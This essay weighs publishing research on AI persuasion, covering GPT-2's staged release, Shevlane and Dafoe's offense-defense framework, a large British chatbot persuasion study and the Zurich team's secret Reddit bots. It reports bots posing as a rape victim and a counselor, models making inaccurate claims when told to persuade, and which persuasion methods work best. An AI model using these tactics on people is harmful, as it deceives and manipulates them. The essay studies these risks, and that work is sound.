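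The credibility scores are a crude but direct measure of how much the model helps an attacker. Switching from the version already public to the largest one would have made a propagandist's text about 3% more credible.

The lack of visible misuse doesn't show that the delay prevented any. It was hard to produce convincing messages with GPT-2 unless a person checked the output, so an immediate release might have been just as uneventful. OpenAI also couldn't observe skilled groups such as intelligence services, and it knew that several governments had experimented with the model. Influence operators later adopted language models, but by then much better ones were available.

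Releasing a model in stages also works only if nobody leaks it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some experts still recommend the approach, but describes the 2022 leak of Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion. The company first let people use it only through a hosted service. Twelve days later, someone leaked the files needed to run it anywhere.

### Who can use a published method

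Both sides of the GPT-2 debate borrowed their arguments from computer security. OpenAI called its policy an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the practice of telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Critics answered that attackers would build such models anyway, that defenders needed to study them, and that secrecy rarely keeps anyone safe. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether these arguments still hold when the target is a society instead of a computer.

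In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and would not have got it otherwise. A skilled intelligence service may discover a method by itself, and a lone scammer may not understand the paper. Shevlane and Dafoe place the attackers who gain most between these two, in a "Goldilocks zone" where they can apply a method but could not have invented it.

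What researchers release determines who is in that zone. An original idea helps capable groups that had not thought of it. Code helps people who couldn't write it, and a trained model helps those who can't afford to train one. Easy-to-use tools bring in still more people.

Defenders gain if the publication tells them something new and they can act on it. To act, they need a fix that works and can be distributed at a reasonable cost. A software company can often write a patch within weeks and install it automatically on millions of machines. Physical systems are harder to fix. When a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key in 2003, locksmiths called the publication irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks.

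Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse is often even harder to fix, because it exploits habits that people need. They mention criminals who used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone. People rely on recognizing each other by voice, and nobody can patch that habit. They also doubt the popular suggestion that researchers should simply "warn society" about generated text. Such a warning could burden people and make them distrust true information, which is what later experiments with deepfake warnings and news coverage found.

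Automatic detection may not solve the problem either. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, and published it partly because it could also detect such text. But when they filtered out the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, and an attacker with access to a detector can filter articles the same way.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases. They argue for this rather than measure it, and they leave out the other benefits of open science. Their paper also predates the evidence that a short notice can roughly halve a chatbot's influence. But that notice came immediately before the conversation. Lessons about manipulation fade, so audiences need reminders, unlike a computer that has been patched.

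Shevlane and Dafoe's most debatable advice is for researchers who say that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They want these researchers to ignore this and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, because if every group reasons that the others will publish, they all will. The advice makes sense where researchers can coordinate, as most of the groups that copied GPT-2 did for a while. It makes less sense when a rival paper is already in press, because holding back then delays defenders without keeping anything from attackers.

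Security researchers also vary how much they publish. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes in some detail two attacks that affected no system in use. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they told the US government first and withheld their methods. Anyone who runs an affected system can switch to newer standards that don't share the weaknesses without knowing the methods, but audiences have no replacement for the habit of believing someone who seems well informed.

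### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Persuasive chatbots are a hard case under this framework because knowing what makes them work helps both manipulators and the people trying to resist them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes these chatbots persuasive in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, and published their findings, code and replication materials.

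Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults talked about political issues, 707 in all, with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. A typical conversation lasted nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue on a 100-point scale before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The table shows how much various changes added to the models' persuasive effect.

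| Change | Added persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.94 and 3.60 (two models) |
| Training for persuasion, models anyone can download | 2.32 |
| Training for persuasion, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, compared with just "be persuasive" | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Tailoring to the individual | 0.43 |

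The successful training method used a second model to predict which of several replies would be most persuasive. Training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and the best instructions by 27%. No method of tailoring added as much as one point, which fits the small effects of tailored ads. Some techniques that psychologists recommend, such as reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than telling the model to be persuasive.

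The persuasion lasted longer than the effects of many warnings. A month after talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o, people still showed 36 to 42% of the initial change.

It also came with lower accuracy. Across the whole study, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. But when a newer version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot combining the most persuasive features would move people by 15.9 points instead of the average 9.4, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

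Telling one model to make up information did not make it more persuasive, so false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. The errors look more like a by-product of packing many claims into a conversation. Conversations with more claims persuaded people more, but the evidence that the number of claims caused this is weaker than the paper's confident tone suggests. The eight kinds of instruction also differed in other ways, and the correlation across them between number of claims and persuasion has a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.99.

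Participants were also paid. Outside a survey, few people may want to spend nine minutes discussing tax policy with an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues call this reluctance perhaps the most important limit on AI persuasion.

### The University of Zurich's bots on Reddit

A team at the University of Zurich wanted to know whether chatbots persuade people who aren't paid to take part and don't know they're being studied. From November 2024 to March 2025, it secretly ran AI accounts on Change My View, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. Users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, they award its writer a "delta".

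The unpublished summary *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes three kinds of AI comment. Some answered only the post. Others also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their earlier posts. A third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. A researcher checked every comment before it went up. The table shows how often comments earned a delta.

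| Comments | Earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, using the post only | 17% | 12 to 23% |
| AI, tailored to the person | 18% | 13 to 25% |
| AI, trained on successful comments | 9% | 5 to 14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2 to 3% |

The first two kinds also did better than at least 96% of the forum's most successful users, so the AI was not just beating people who write hasty replies. But the figures are less solid than they look, because the researchers could use only 478 of the 1,061 posts the bots commented on. Users or moderators had deleted the rest. A delta is also a public courtesy, and nobody checked whether people still held their new view a week later.

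Some bots also pretended to be people with relevant experience. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), one posed as a rape victim, one as a trauma counselor and one as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The results don't show how much of the persuasion came from good arguments and how much from a false life story.

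Tailoring, the most intrusive part of the design, added about one percentage point, well within the margin of error. The much larger British study, which recruited people openly, also found that tailoring added little.

### Why the Zurich team withheld its paper

The team told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators informed users on 26 April, and the reaction was furious. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I’ve ever seen". No users had consented to the experiment, and the forum's rules banned AI comments. The researchers argued that asking for consent would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule.

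The university's ethics committee, whose advice was not binding, had raised similar concerns in advance. It had advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

When the moderators asked the university to block publication, it replied that the risks were minimal, that the study had yielded important insights, and that suppressing them would be disproportionate. It also gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Reddit then threatened legal action, and within days the team apologized, stopped using its data and decided not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that, according to the university, the researchers made this decision "of their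 own accord", though the legal threat makes it hard to know how free the choice was.

The moderators opposed publication mainly to deter researchers, not to keep information from manipulators. In a statement quoted in BroBible's *Researchers Facing Possible Legal Action After Performing Unauthorized AI Experiment On Reddit*, they argued that publishing would encourage more experiments on people without their consent, and that losing a publication was a reasonable penalty. This is a good argument, because publication is much of what an academic gains from an experiment. But a rule meant to discipline researchers doesn't necessarily keep information from anyone else.

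In this case it withheld very little. The team had already shared its summary online, and Retraction Watch saved a copy before the link stopped working. News coverage revealed part of the team's instructions to its models. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a paper by outside researchers, analyzes the tactics in 1,532 of the bots' comments.

### What the public and manipulators gained

Withholding the Zurich paper hurt the public more than it hurt manipulators. Someone planning a similar campaign could still read that the bots had succeeded and roughly how they worked. The summary also reported that no user had voiced a suspicion that AI wrote the comments. The public learned from the news that such bots exist, but independent experts could not check the striking comparison with human users against a full paper.

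The publicity probably made the forum's users more suspicious, perhaps of each other. Sara Gilbert, research director of a Cornell lab that studies online communities, asked whether people there would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. People come to this forum to change their minds, so general distrust would be especially harmful there.

They might have been reassured by a Reddit spokesperson's statement to Research Live that the company had identified most of the accounts before the team disclosed the experiment. If so, Reddit could recognize bots that its users could not, presumably from signs other than the text. It would have been useful for the public to know how well detection had worked, although the details would also have helped bot operators hide.

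The public gained much more from the British study. It gave regulators reason to worry less about tailoring and more about how developers train their models. It also found that the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, while the share of its claims that were accurate was about 12.5 points lower. OpenAI does not reveal what training caused the difference, so the public could learn about it only through outside testing.

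Ordinary readers could learn that a chatbot that makes many factual claims isn't necessarily accurate. No one has tested whether knowing this makes them more resistant. In one conversation, the newer GPT-4o could make more than 25 checkable claims, far more than most people would look up. In the experiments on warnings, extra detail made no detectable difference to how well people resisted.

Publication gave manipulators a ranking of methods, and the easiest of the effective ones takes a single instruction. Anyone could have tried it, but few could have known that it worked better than the alternatives, because finding out took tens of thousands of participants. Manipulators also learned that they don't need to lie, and a campaign that avoids lying would be harder for fact-checkers to expose.

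The findings on training would mostly help groups in the Goldilocks zone. Training raised the persuasive effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Operators could use such a model to avoid the safeguards and monitoring of commercial services. They would still need programmers and a large set of conversations, their own or someone else's, with measurements of how people's opinions changed. A state contractor might manage that, but a lone scammer probably wouldn't.

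It isn't known how much manipulators have used the study, but *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) cites reports that political campaigns and covert operations now use AI to hold conversations with the public. Some of them might have found the study's methods by trial and error, so how much publication helped them depends on how long that would have taken.

### Publishing results without the materials

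Researchers can also publish their findings but withhold whatever would make them easy to use. Guo and colleagues, who taught people to recognize persuasion strategies, plan to release their survey data and the 280 claims that participants rated. They are withholding the instructions they used to generate misleading claims, a larger labelled collection, and the teaching material, but will consider each request from other researchers.

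Defenders lose little when researchers withhold the instructions, but they need the teaching material to learn from. If that were withheld too, a school that wanted to use it would first have to convince the researchers that the school could be trusted. The same explanation of a persuasion strategy can help a reader notice it and a propagandist apply it, so withholding the explanation keeps it from both. The propagandist probably loses less, because most persuasion strategies are old.

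*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) deals with a newer technique, posting material online so that AI search engines will cite it. The researchers published their measurements but not their templates for writing such posts. They argue that companies already sell this service, that defenders need the measurements more than manipulators do, and that nobody could judge how serious the problem is without those measurements.

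The commercial market is a good reason to think that publication adds little, but only for manipulators who can afford to hire such a company. The claim about who needs the numbers is less certain, because the measurements show how much the choice of platform and the number of posts matter, and the researchers acknowledge that attackers could use this to choose targets. A seller's customers may know how to place a post without knowing whether it works. Withholding the templates still makes sense, because publishing them would save attackers effort and give defenders little information.

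### A break-even sum

How much a publication can acceptably help manipulators depends on how many people it protects. The calculation below is an illustration, and its inputs are invented except where a source is named.

Let the total effect of a manipulative technique be 1 before anyone publishes it. Publication brings a warning to a share *r* of the audience, and the warning cuts persuasion among those people by a share *d*. Publication also raises the attackers' total effect by a share *u*, because their messages work better or they can send more of them. The new total is

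(1 + u)(1 − rd)

Publishing reduces manipulation if this is less than 1, which means

u < rd / (1 − rd)

Orchinik and Rand found that warning people before they talked with a chatbot cut persuasion by about 48%, which gives *d* = 0.48. If the warning reaches 5% of the audience, *rd* is 0.024, and publishing does more good than harm only if the attackers' gain stays below about 2.5%. If the warning reaches everyone, that limit rises to 92%.

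In the table's third column, only a quarter of the protection is left by the time people encounter the technique. In the last column, the protection lasts, but the warning also makes people distrust honest messages. The figures in that column are based on the assumption that honest messages shift opinions twice as much in total as manipulative ones do, and that the warning removes a tenth of the honest messages' effect.

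| Share of the audience warned | Largest acceptable uplift | If a quarter of the protection is left | If the warning also causes distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| 25% | 14% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| 50% | 32% | 6.4% | 18% |
| 100% | 92% | 14% | 54% |

A quarter may be too high for publicity that people read once. But the attackers' advantage ends once they would have discovered the method anyway. Suppose a warning reaches half the audience and fully protects them for one month. Over a year, publishing does more good than harm only if the uplift is below 2%. If the attackers would have found the method after three months, the limit rises to about 9%.

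Distrust can tip the balance even if manipulators gain nothing. If honest messages have *k* times the total effect of manipulative ones, and the warning removes a share *e* of that effect, the condition becomes

u < r(d − ke) / (1 − rd)

Once *ke* is larger than *d*, publishing does net harm however small the uplift. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, warnings about a chatbot's political bias removed about a quarter of an accurate correction's effect. If a warning about manipulation weakened honest persuasion as much, publishing would do net harm wherever honest persuasion was more than about twice as large as manipulation, as it presumably is in most people's lives. This calculation gives equal weight to a point of lost learning and a point of manipulation, and someone who fears manipulation more would accept more distrust.

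The British study's figures give a rough idea of what *u* could be. If its results led manipulators to use the best instructions in a quarter of their conversations, making those conversations 27% more persuasive, their total effect would rise by about 7%. Leaving distrust aside, a warning that kept its full strength would have to reach 13% of the audience to offset this increase, or 53% if only a quarter of its protection lasted.

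The sum counts the warning and the method together, but they can be published separately. Anyone can publish a short notice like Orchinik and Rand's with *u* close to zero. If a detailed paper also comes out, its uplift has to be weighed against what the details add, such as letting other researchers find mistakes or AI companies test their own models.
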